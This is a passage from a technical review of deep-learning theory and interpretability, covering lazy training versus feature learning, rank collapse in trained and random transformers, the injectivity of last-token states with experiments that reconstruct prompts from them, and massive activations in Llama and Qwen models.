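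High sensitivity to a direction is also not evidence that the network uses it. Skip connections copy whatever is in the residual stream to the final layer, so a direction can have a singular value near one even if no branch responds to it. The untrained OLMo had learned no features, yet it had the highest end-to-end effective rank of the networks that Fernando and Guitchounts measured.

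## Whether results for random weights carry over to trained networks

Most of the results so far describe untrained networks with random weights, but interpretability researchers study trained networks. To infer from the theory that a probe will fail at layer 30 of a language model, for example, we must also assume that the trained weights behave like random ones in whatever respect the probe depends on, such as how similar they make the representations of different tokens, even if they differ in every other respect.

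A few results hold for any weights, trained or random. Dong and colleagues' bound for pure attention depends only on the norms of the weight matrices, and the main obstacle to applying it to real transformers is their skip connections. Once all tokens in a prompt have identical vectors, no standard block can separate them. But the correlation maps, the critical scale of attention scores and the singular value distributions all assume that weights are independent of the vectors they multiply, and training breaks that assumption.

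### Lazy training and feature learning

How badly training upsets the theory depends on how far it moves the hidden activations. A network with a single input number x and n hidden units shows that this distance can depend on the scaling of the output:

f(x) = n^(−a) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

The weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance one, and the exponent a sets the output scale. For simplicity, let φ be the identity and x = 1, so that the uᵢ are also the hidden activations, and suppose we train only the uᵢ. The gradient of f with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ/nᵃ, so gradient descent shifts each uᵢ by kvᵢ, with the same k for all units. This changes the output by n^(−a) Σᵢ kvᵢ², or about k·n^(1−a). Raising the output by 1 therefore takes a k of about n^(a−1).

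| Width n | Typical shift, a = 1/2 | Similarity of old and new activations | Typical shift, a = 1 | Similarity of old and new activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.9999995 | 1 | 0.71 |

With a = 1/2, each activation barely moves, but all n shifts push the output in the same direction. With a = 1, each unit influences the output so little that the activations have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width.

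The first case is an example of lazy training, in which a network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term and showed that width is not the only cause, since a large enough output multiplier can make almost any model lazy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the earlier paper's experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. The hidden weights grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions when the multiplier was 0.1, but hardly moved when it was 30, even though the error fell.

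The second case is feature learning. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, analysed a broad family of ways to scale the weights and learning rates of feed-forward networks with width. They proved that if training is stable and changes the output at all, the infinite-width limit is either lazy or learns features, never both. Their proof assumes a nonlinearity like tanh or a smoothed ReLU. (A linear network that trains only its first layer, like the example above, is a known exception.)

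The theorem implies that, at infinite width, correlation maps are guaranteed to describe a trained network only where training has not improved the performance of a linear probe, meaning a new linear classifier trained on the frozen activations. The maps predict the overlaps between hidden vectors. In the lazy limit, training does not change these overlaps, so the maps would still be exact, but Yang and Hu point out that a linear probe then does no better than it would have done before training. They prove that the overlaps do change in the feature-learning limit. Attribution from output to input could still be applied to a learned function in either limit, because training changes the output in both.

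Yang and Hu illustrated the difference with word embeddings. The lazy embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning ones separated cities from states. The standard scaling of weights also gives a lazy limit, but they stress that finite-width networks with that scaling do learn features. Fine-tuning may be closer to lazy training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuned language models stay near a linear approximation around their pretrained weights, but those weights are not random.

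Feature learning can affect some neurons more than others. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent with added noise. With too few training examples, the weights kept roughly their random distribution. Above a critical number of examples, a few neurons aligned strongly with the target while most stayed near their starting point. In such a network, random-weight theory could describe the average neuron well but fail to describe the few that an interpretability researcher would look for.

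### Depth and the scale of transformer branches

A similar choice arises in transformers when scaling the residual branches. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) multiplied each branch by a constant divided by L^α, where L is the number of layers and α is between 1/2 and 1. Before training, the branches add random vectors whose sum over L layers has a size of about √L/L^α. As the network gets deeper, this size stays constant if α = 1/2 but shrinks toward zero if α = 1, in which case the residual stream passes through all the layers almost unchanged.

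With α = 1/2, the scaling Noci and colleagues used to limit rank collapse, the network has structure at initialization that signal propagation theory can predict. But in the limit of infinite depth, the weights inside the attention and feed-forward layers stay at their initial values, although many tiny updates still add up to a change in the residual stream. With α = 1, the weights inside these layers do change during training, but almost none of the structure that the theory describes exists at initialization.

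Similarities between inputs before training were also a poor guide to those after training. Bordelon and colleagues compared image transformers of 4 and 64 layers with α = 1 and found that these similarities differed quite a lot between the two depths before training but were quite close afterwards. They caution that large networks in practice are generally not close to these limits. Their language models were small, and their exact theory covers plain stochastic gradient descent, not the Adam optimiser that most language models use.

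### Random-looking weights and changed representations

Trained weight matrices can look much like random ones. Random matrix theory predicts the range in which nearly all singular values of a large random matrix fall, and many singular values still fall within it after training. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that query matrices depart strongly from this prediction, with large outliers, while attention-output matrices stay closer to it. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) followed a language model through training and found that the number of singular values needed to make up 99 per cent of the sum of their squares in an attention matrix fell only from about 590 to between 550 and 575. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the outliers as the learned part, but warns that the cutoff for outliers is approximate because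 trained weights are not Gaussian.

This resemblance does not establish the premise for activations, because a single outlier can have a large effect while barely changing χ, which is an average over all directions. If a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that preserves squared lengths on average gains a component that stretches the direction between two classes tenfold, χ rises only from 1 to about 1.02.

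Measurements of the representations contradict the premise of lazy training more directly. Lazy training would leave most of an input's nearest neighbours unchanged. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared these neighbours across different vision and text models. Random networks from different architecture families shared about 54 per cent of their neighbours on average, but pretrained and random networks shared only 19 per cent.

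Training also changes the outputs. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) measured how steeply the scores of the 500 most likely next tokens fall with rank in two Pythia models. The fitted exponent was about 0.20 at step 0, near the value of 0.3 for Gaussian numbers. It rose to about 1.5 by step 8,000 and was about 1.6 after training.

Token embeddings remain nearly orthogonal after training in many models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that their pairwise cosine similarities stay tightly centred near zero, apart from a slight shift towards positive values and a longer tail of similar pairs. The theory's usual starting point, nearly unrelated input vectors, is therefore reasonable for trained models, but this finding doesn't show what the later layers do to these vectors.

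### Trained and random versions of GPT-2 and ALBERT

The most direct test is to pass the same text through a trained network and a random one. An informal comparison, published as a forum post in 2026, did this for the 36-layer GPT-2 Large and a norm-matched random version of it. It measured the share of token pairs within a prompt whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.9. Most pairs passed that threshold by layer 5 in the random model, but not in the trained one. In the trained model, most of the very similar pairs belonged to small clusters, while the other tokens stayed further apart.

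ALBERT is a useful second case because it applies one block repeatedly, so it can run for more layers than it had in training. When the base version, trained with 12 layers, ran for longer, the effective rank of its token matrix began to fall at around layer 12, and by about layer 20 all tokens of a prompt pointed in the same direction. An ALBERT with random weights collapsed almost immediately.

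The post concludes that the architecture pushes tokens together and that the weights learn to counteract this. The timing in ALBERT fits that conclusion, since the weights kept tokens apart for about as many layers as the model used in training. But beyond layer 12 the block also receives inputs unlike any it received in training, so its behaviour there might be weak evidence of how it behaves in the normal range.

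The evidence is also limited. The experiment used nine prompts of at most about 500 tokens, one of which just repeated a full stop, and the post focuses on GPT-2 Large because it looked most interesting in a preliminary analysis. The post describes as strange that all the trained models have an effective rank of around 250, though their widths range from 768 to 1,600 or more. Prompt length may partly explain this, because a matrix with 500 rows cannot have a rank above 500, whatever its width.

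Trained models don't avoid collapse entirely, either. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports partial rank collapse in GPT-2 Medium, a finding compatible with the small clusters in GPT-2 Large. The collapse disappeared when the paper's own variant replaced ordinary attention.

Without a step-0 model in the comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-2 Large started out collapsed and became less so during training. The choice of random baseline could also matter a lot, as the earlier calculation for uniform attention in a pre-norm transformer shows. Suppose the tokens start with a similarity of 0.2 and pass through 36 attention layers. The similarity ends at 0.98 if the branches have a scale of 1, but at 0.26 if the scale is 0.1. A trained model with a similarity of 0.6 would seem to have resisted collapse when compared with the first baseline, but to have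 moved towards it when compared with the second.

Untrained transformers do show some contraction. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that randomly initialised transformers pull the last-token vectors of different sequences together as depth increases. This collapse across prompts affects the dataset matrix and leads untrained models to favour the same next token for almost any text. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) likewise found that the covariance between hidden representations in its random transformers was about 25 times as large with 32 layers as with 2. Neither result shows how similar the tokens of a single prompt were in GPT-2 before training.

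### Training that lowers the effective rank

Training can also make representations more alike. Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues (2020) found in classifiers at the end of training. The final-layer vectors of each class cluster tightly around their mean, while the class means spread out evenly. Unlike the collapse in random networks, neural collapse removes only the differences that the task does not need.

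Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, report a similar selectivity in a small residual feed-forward network trained to fill in masked tokens in artificial sequences. The network had six blocks, 64 entries per vector, 16 token types and no attention. For sequences with a short memory, the effective rank (computed from unsquared singular values) fell only from 16.0 to 15.2 across the layers before training, but from 14.4 to 1.7 after training. For sequences with a long memory, the trained network kept an effective rank of 8 to 11 throughout. Averaging the tokens of each sequence first would have suggested a strong collapse for long-memory sequences too, because these sequences stay on a few tokens and their averages form clusters.

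Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards what is irrelevant to prediction and preserves what is relevant. Their set-up cannot support this, because the network processes each position separately, a masked token enters as a vector of zeros, and only masked positions count towards the loss. Training therefore adjusts only the network's response to the zero vector, and the most the network can learn is how common each token is overall. The vectors whose rank they measured belong to unmasked tokens, which never affected the loss. Their formula also does not subtract the mean, so part of the fall in rank could come from a large vector that the trained blocks add to every token, which would leave the differences between tokens intact.

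The experiment is still a counterexample to the idea that training always raises the effective rank, because only the random network preserved it.

### Tokens spread out while sensitivity narrows

The GPT-2 comparison suggests that training makes the tokens of a prompt less alike. However, the effective rank of OLMo's input-output Jacobian fell about eightfold during training. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of collapse, one in the token matrix and the other in how the output responds to small changes in the input.

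The same operation can make tokens less similar and lower the effective rank of a layer's Jacobian. Take two tokens at (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first entry. A layer that leaves the first entry alone and multiplies the second by 20 turns them into (10, 20) and (10, −20), with a similarity of −0.6. Its Jacobian has singular values of 20 and 1, so its effective rank, computed from the squared singular values, is 1.02, compared with 2 for a layer that changes nothing. The layer separates the tokens by amplifying the direction in which they differ, and the effective rank falls because the layer amplifies that direction much more than the other.

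Work on feed-forward networks suggests that training favours this kind of selective amplification. Simon and colleagues describe a regularity that Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) found in the first-layer weights W₁ of trained networks:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

The left side measures how strongly the layer stretches each input direction, and the right side measures how sensitive the output f is to each direction, averaged over the data. After training, the layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output. The rule is approximate and only partly explained, but similar versions hold in deeper layers. It does not establish that the same process produced the narrow Jacobians of Llama or OLMo.

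The two trends also have different baselines: a norm-matched random model for the token comparison, and step 0 for the eightfold fall in OLMo. Larger weights alone can make tokens more alike and the Jacobian narrower, as the calculations for random branches showed. Matching the norms removes that effect, so GPT-2's lower token similarity probably reflects learned structure. For the Jacobian, Fernando and Guitchounts' random replacements controlled for size, and their results also suggest learned structure.

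It is less certain whether tokens become less alike during training. To settle this, researchers would need to measure both quantities in one model, such as OLMo, at step 0, after training and in a norm-matched copy. Heap and colleagues found that the choice of baseline also matters for SAE scores.

### What a theory of training could offer interpretability

Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They compare this theory to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, to biology. They expect the theory to help interpretability in two ways.

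One role for theory is to make the working assumptions of interpretability research precise and, where necessary, challenge them. Four of these assumptions are that features correspond to directions in activation space, that particular components of the network contain them, that each feature is active on only a small share of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. With a suitable theory, researchers could determine when each assumption holds and whether it follows from the training process and the statistics of the data. They could then know before using a probe whether a property should vary along a single direction, which they cannot learn from a correlation map.

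The other is to explain how mechanisms form. Interpretability researchers have mostly described what trained networks contain, though some have studied how particular mechanisms appear during training. One example is induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Simon and colleagues also expect interpretability discoveries to help theorists by giving them specific phenomena to explain and more realistic data to model.

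Nearly all of this help would come from a theory of training. In their account, calculations for random weights were the first step towards infinite-width theory and covered a network's statistics only at initialisation. They say that even a complete theory of training would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. Their open problems include formally defining "feature" and working out how that definition would relate to the distinction between lazy training and feature learning, which is more precise but less informative about what a network represents.

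## Whether a collapsed representation still determines the input

Token vectors can converge, and the distances between inputs can shrink, without the network destroying information about the input. If two prompts leave different vectors behind, however close, someone who knows the network can in principle tell them apart. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a result about the last-token state of transformers that generate text, which is the last token's vector in the final layer, from which the model predicts the next token. The map from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different states, both before training and after any finite number of gradient steps.

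*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some pairs of prompts, the last-token states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. This is compatible with the previous theorem, because two states can be arbitrarily close without being equal.

### Why exact collisions almost never happen

Fix two prompts s and s′, and let θ stand for all the weights of the model. The squared distance between the two last-token states r is

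h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

and the prompts collide if h(θ) = 0. The proof has three steps.

The first uses the fact that h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are all real-analytic, and so is any combination of them. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, w − w² is zero only at w = 0 and w = 1, and a number drawn from a Gaussian distribution has zero probability of being exactly either. The argument does not cover ReLU, which is not analytic and is zero for every negative input. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 openly documented language models and found that all use analytic activation functions.

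The second step shows that h is not zero everywhere, which requires only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switching off all layers and giving the two final positions different starting vectors separates them. If they differ earlier, a single attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. The step therefore succeeds for every pair of prompts in a standard model, and because there are finitely many prompts up to a maximum length, all their collision sets together still have measure zero. The step can fail for other architectures. Barbero and colleagues show that without position information or a causal mask, the strings "10" and "1100" produce the same vectors whatever the weights, because attention then depends only on the proportions of the tokens.

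The third step shows that training does not push the weights into this set. A gradient update could do so only by mapping a whole region of weights into a set of measure zero. For example, with the loss w²/2 and a step size of 1, gradient descent sends every starting value of w to 0, so the derivative of the update is zero everywhere. For a transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues calculate the determinant of the update's Jacobian at the point where all weights are zero. It is (1 − η²m²)^d, where η is the step size, d is the width, and m, which is below 1, is the distance between the target distribution and a uniform one. This value is positive when η is between 0 and 1. Because the determinant is an analytic function of the weights and is nonzero at this point, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the update is locally invertible, so it cannot map a whole region into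 a set of measure zero.

The proof covers plain and stochastic gradient descent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates. Developers of large models commonly use both, so the guarantee does not cover those models, though this does not mean collisions are likely in them.

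A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives no minimum distance between states, so two states that differ only in the fortieth decimal place count as distinct. The theorems about exact rank have a similar limitation.

### How close different prompts come

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 prompts of web text, encyclopedia articles and Python code through models from the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families and four others, and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. At every layer, the closest pair was far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. In the four other models, the smallest distances were:

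| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the distances between prompts grow with depth because the vectors get longer. After rescaling for length, the separation stayed roughly stable across layers, so the increase does not mean that later layers make prompts easier to tell apart.

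The threshold is also far below the errors that occur in practice. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that switching between two 16-bit number formats changed the states of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by an average of 0.002 in the first layer and 0.93 in the last. The comparison across models is rough, but 0.93 is more than the smallest last-layer distance in Llama 3.1 8B. Someone matching a stored state against states recomputed in another format could confuse two inputs whose states are that close.

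In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. This matches the count for Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens if only pairs that share a prompt and differ in the appended token are included. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give about 13 billion. These pairs are easy to distinguish because the skip connections carry the last token's own embedding to the final layer. It is harder to distinguish long prompts that differ only in a single early token. Such pairs cannot occur in this test and must be rare among randomly sampled texts.

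This also affects how to read their results on prompt length. In GPT-2 and Gemma 3, the minimum distance rose over short lengths and then levelled off, which they take as evidence that longer prompts stay separable. But two unrelated long prompts differ in many tokens. Von Strauss divided the distance between states by the number of differing tokens and found that, for the hardest pairs, this ratio falls as prompts get longer. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, since the ratio must fall if the distance levels off while the number of differing tokens keeps growing.

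Rounding the weights is a different test from rounding the activations, because it produces a slightly different network whose activations can still take finely spaced values. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded weights to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. They say that rounding more than doubled the minimum distances, but their figures for 4-bit weights show increases of 79 per cent for Llama and 54 per cent for Mistral. Von Strauss rounded the activations and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

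### When differences fall below rounding error

Barbero and colleagues compare a prompt of n tokens with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token. Their theorem assumes that the token vectors are bounded and that the effect of position on attention fades with distance. In the first layer, the extra copy changes the attention average at the last position by an amount of order 1/n. Both prompts end in the same token, so the skip connection adds the same vector to both averages. The two last-position states therefore enter the second layer nearly equal, and the same argument applies to each later layer. For a fixed number of layers, the distance between them goes to zero as n grows, though it can stay above zero at every length. If the last tokens differed, the skip connection could keep the states apart.

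The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of code, most of which differed only by extra newlines at the end.

Rounding can hide such a difference when attention averages over many tokens. Suppose attention is uniform over T tokens and the same entry equals 1 in every token's vector. Changing that entry to 2 in one token raises the average to 1 + 1/T. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, and values above 1 round down to 1 up to and including the halfway point, 1 + 1/256, so the change disappears when T is at least 256.

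This is the worst case, because the average starts exactly on a number the format can represent. If it starts at a random point between 1 and 2, a shift of 1/T changes the rounded value with probability 128/T. At 10,000 tokens this probability is 1.3 per cent, so about 52 entries would still change in a vector of 4,096 such entries. Prompts that repeat one token are close to the worst case, since the average of identical vectors is the vector itself, whose entries are already rounded.

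That may partly explain what Barbero and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B. Once a string of 1s in the prompt reached about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the final representation by an amount near machine precision. The representations converged more slowly with random digits, and a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

They also asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. They connect this with the loss of information in the last-token state. But the answers improved considerably when the prompt hinted that the digit was not necessarily a one, so the zero must still have been distinguishable somewhere in the model.

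Finite precision also makes some collisions unavoidable. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, by Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, points out that transformers operate on a finite number of bits. A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and specifying one token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. So there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the count does not show that any two texts a person would write collide.

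Barbero and colleagues describe a related loss, in which the last-token state can become insensitive to small changes in particular input tokens. They call this over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks. Their bound on this sensitivity sums over all paths through the layers from a token to the final state. It weights each path by the product of the attention weights along it, after adding 1 for the skip connection to the weight of any step that stays at the same position. Early tokens have more paths. In a three-layer model with 100 tokens, the first token has 5,050 and the last has one.

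They infer from this that the last token's information survives only if it attends strongly to itself in every layer. That overlooks the skip connection in their own formula, which gives the single path a weight of at least 1. With uniform attention and no rescaling by normalisation, the weights in this example add up to 0.33 for the first token, 0.05 for the fiftieth, 0.03 for the ninety-ninth and 1.03 for the last. Influence therefore falls along the prompt for every token except the last. The first token's share of the weight grows as layers are added. The decline along the prompt may help explain why language models retrieve facts more reliably from the beginning of a prompt than from the middle. Facts near the end are also easier to retrieve, which Barbero and colleagues attribute to a preference for recent tokens learned in training.

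### Present but unreadable

These results concern different conditions that a state might meet, and each can hold while the next one fails.

| Condition | Requirement | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distinctness | Two prompts' states are unequal as real numbers | Identical embeddings; no position information |
| Distinctness at finite precision | The states still differ after rounding | Long runs of one token; coarse rounding |
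| Readability | A simple probe predicts a property on prompts outside its training set | A scrambled code; interference from other tokens |

A thought experiment separates the last condition from the others. Suppose a network receives every combination of twenty yes-or-no properties, about a million, and assigns each its own random vector of 1,000 entries. The mapping is injective, and the vectors are so far apart that rounding does not matter. Anyone with the full table of vectors can look up all twenty properties of an input from its vector without error.

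A linear probe for the first property, however, is right only half of the time on combinations outside its training set, because combinations that share the property have unrelated vectors. It might still do well on its training set, since a linear probe with 1,000 weights can fit arbitrary labels on 1,000 random vectors. Even a least-squares probe trained on all million combinations would classify only about 51 per cent of them correctly.

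Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct for exact real numbers. They also describe injectivity as a sound foundation for probing, but it offers little support because a scrambled code is injective too. Injectivity is also not evidence that training has produced a useful representation, because the theorem covers untrained models as well.

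Trained networks are unlikely to use a fully scrambled code. Each layer reads the residual stream through linear maps, so any information that later layers use must be at least partly linearly accessible. Later layers, like probes, can have trouble using faint differences, because amplifying the differences also amplifies noise. *TIDE* (2026) describes tokens whose states become nearly indistinguishable in similar contexts. The most notable examples are numerals, for which the effect persists into the final layer. The paper also gives a bound implying that no feed-forward layer, however wide, can separate a pair of such tokens without destabilising other inputs.

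Interference from other tokens can make a probe fail well before rounding does. Take uniform attention again, with token vectors whose d entries are independent and have mean zero and variance one. To test whether a token with vector u occurs in the prompt, a linear probe can compute the dot product of u with the average. One occurrence adds about d/T, while the other tokens add a random amount with a standard deviation of about √(d/T), so one occurrence shifts the result by about √(d/T) standard deviations. For d = 4,096 and a threshold halfway between the two cases, the probe is wrong 0.07 per cent of the time with 100 tokens, 16 per cent with 1,000 and 37 per cent with 10,000. This interference comes from the prompt itself, so more precise arithmetic would not reduce it, unlike the rounding noise that limits probes in deep feed-forward networks.

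### Recovering the prompt in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues used injectivity to build an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's states. It requires the model's weights and the states at every position. In a causal model, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. SIPIT therefore starts at the first position and runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state. It then fixes that token and moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Recovery remains exact if the error in each observed state is less than half the distance between the two closest states that candidate tokens produce.

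On 100 such prompts, SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt in 28 seconds on average. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Trying them in random order also worked but took more than an hour. With 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SIPIT recovered all the 10-token test prompts after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token.

These successes are only a limited test of the main theorem. At each position, SIPIT has to distinguish only prompts that differ in their last token alone, whereas under the theorem a single state determines the entire prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

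Recovery can be harder even with the states at all positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) tested a method that adjusts a continuous embedding until the model's output matches the observed state, and only then checks the nearest real tokens. On 10-token prompts in GPT-2 small, it recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly with 1,000 optimisation steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates. Since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, the better result relies partly on something close to exhaustive search. When the search had settled in the wrong region, further steps did not help. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used for comparison and took 0.65 seconds per token, against about 31 for the more accurate version of the new method.

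The errors were easy to detect because a correct reconstruction matched the observed states almost to floating-point precision, while a single wrong token raised the accumulated mismatch by about ten orders of magnitude. The states were therefore clearly distinct even where the gradient search could not find the right token.

Common words such as "the", "and" and "of" accounted for many of the failures. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the crowding of such words in embedding space, and suggest that rarer, more sensitive words are easier to recover. But they report counts of failures, and common words would have the highest counts even if every token were equally hard to recover. Frequency could also explain why 417 of the 542 failures were tokens that begin with a space, as most English words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. Failure rates per token would test the crowding explanation better.

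Recovery from a single last-token state appears to be much harder. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the whole prompt from that state. The share of tokens it recovered fell steeply with prompt length:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
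| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

A decoder reached 4.7 per cent at 512 tokens for a smaller transformer with random weights, so much of the score at that length may come from guessing common tokens.

Badger concludes that language model states contain relatively little information about the input. Taken literally, this conflicts with the injectivity theorem, but Badger uses a practical definition of information. It accepts that language models are invertible over a finite set of prompts, in the sense that each prompt gets its own state. The experiments test whether someone can find the inverse with a fixed computing budget, about 24 hours on one H100 processor. They therefore measure how readable the input is to a reader far more powerful than a linear probe.

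The size of the state does not explain the poor recovery. Badger also trained transformers as autoencoders, which only had to reproduce their input from one state of 512 entries. They recovered 95 per cent of tokens in new texts of 256 tokens and 43 per cent in texts of 512 tokens. An architecture without attention, with states of 1,024 entries, recovered 92 per cent at the longer length. Predicting the next token usually requires only a small part of the prompt, so ordinary language model training does little to make the last-token state keep the rest in a form that a decoder can easily learn to read.

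## Anisotropy, massive activations and effective rank in trained transformers

Some measurements of trained language models show the middle layers compressing a prompt to almost a single direction, while others show activations spread over about 90 per cent of the available dimensions. Researchers have reported both kinds of result for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from a single token in each prompt and from how the researchers processed the data before computing a rank.

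### A shared component and a loss of differences

Token vectors are anisotropic when they concentrate in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity, as Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, define it. In the simplest case each vector is a sum m + e, where m is the same for all tokens and e is the token's own part, at right angles to m. Two tokens with unrelated own parts of equal length then have the cosine similarity

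|m|² / (|m|² + |e|²)

Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared component m and an individual component e, where the individual components are equally long and orthogonal to m and to each other. If m is ten times as long as e, the cosine similarity between any two vectors is about 0.99. Subtracting m from both reduces it to zero. Across all the vectors, the individual components may point in thousands of different directions.

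Rank collapse can also produce a similarity of 0.99 between the tokens of a prompt. Under rank collapse, however, the common vector usually depends on the prompt, and the differences between tokens keep shrinking relative to it with depth. In an anisotropic model, m can be the same for all texts and e need not shrink. Comparing token pairs within a prompt with pairs from different prompts therefore helps to distinguish rank collapse from anisotropy. A similarity of 0.99 within prompts and 0.1 between them suggests that tokens converge inside each prompt. If both are 0.99, a fixed shared component is more likely. The exception is causal models whose prompts all start with the same marker, because full collapse would give the same result there. In that case, one has to check whether a probe can still tell the tokens apart.

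Some papers use "anisotropy" for a different quantity, the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. A single very long token vector brings this ratio close to one even if all the token vectors are orthogonal to each other.

### How one token outgrows the rest

Trained transformers contain such vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these massive activations through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). A few entries of the residual stream, usually at the first token, jump to values in the thousands in an early layer, stay that large through most of the network and return to normal near the end. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and feed-forward blocks in total, block 14 adds the large values, the skip connections carry them along, and blocks 70 and 72 add values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

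The jump comes from the gated feed-forward layer, which multiplies two projections of its input. In the blocks that create massive activations, the output in an affected entry is approximately

λ (s·h)² = λ d cos²θ

where h is the normalised input of length √d, s is a direction that all the affected entries share, θ is the angle between the two, and λ is a large constant for that entry. At a width of 4,096, d cos²θ is about 1 for an input in a random direction and 1,024 for an input with a cosine of 0.5. Moderate alignment with s is therefore enough to raise the output a thousandfold.

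The first token reaches this alignment because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Training has produced a map that turns nearly any token towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, but rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and newlines can also produce them in later positions, since they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

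Normalisation then divides the vector by its length, which makes all but the massive entries negligible. Attention layers then receive nearly the same vector whichever token came first, so it works like a learned constant. This fits an earlier finding, described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), that models with explicit learnable biases in their attention layers do not form massive activations.

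The theory of random networks does not predict any of this. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tested whether massive activations are a temporary burst of growth caused by non-normal attention. It rejected this explanation because attention amplified differences at most 16-fold, while the massive activations reached about 3,000 and sat in fixed entries, such as 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2. Massive activations also depend on alignment between particular rows of the weight matrices, which a norm-matched random model would not have.

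### The fall in entropy in the middle layers

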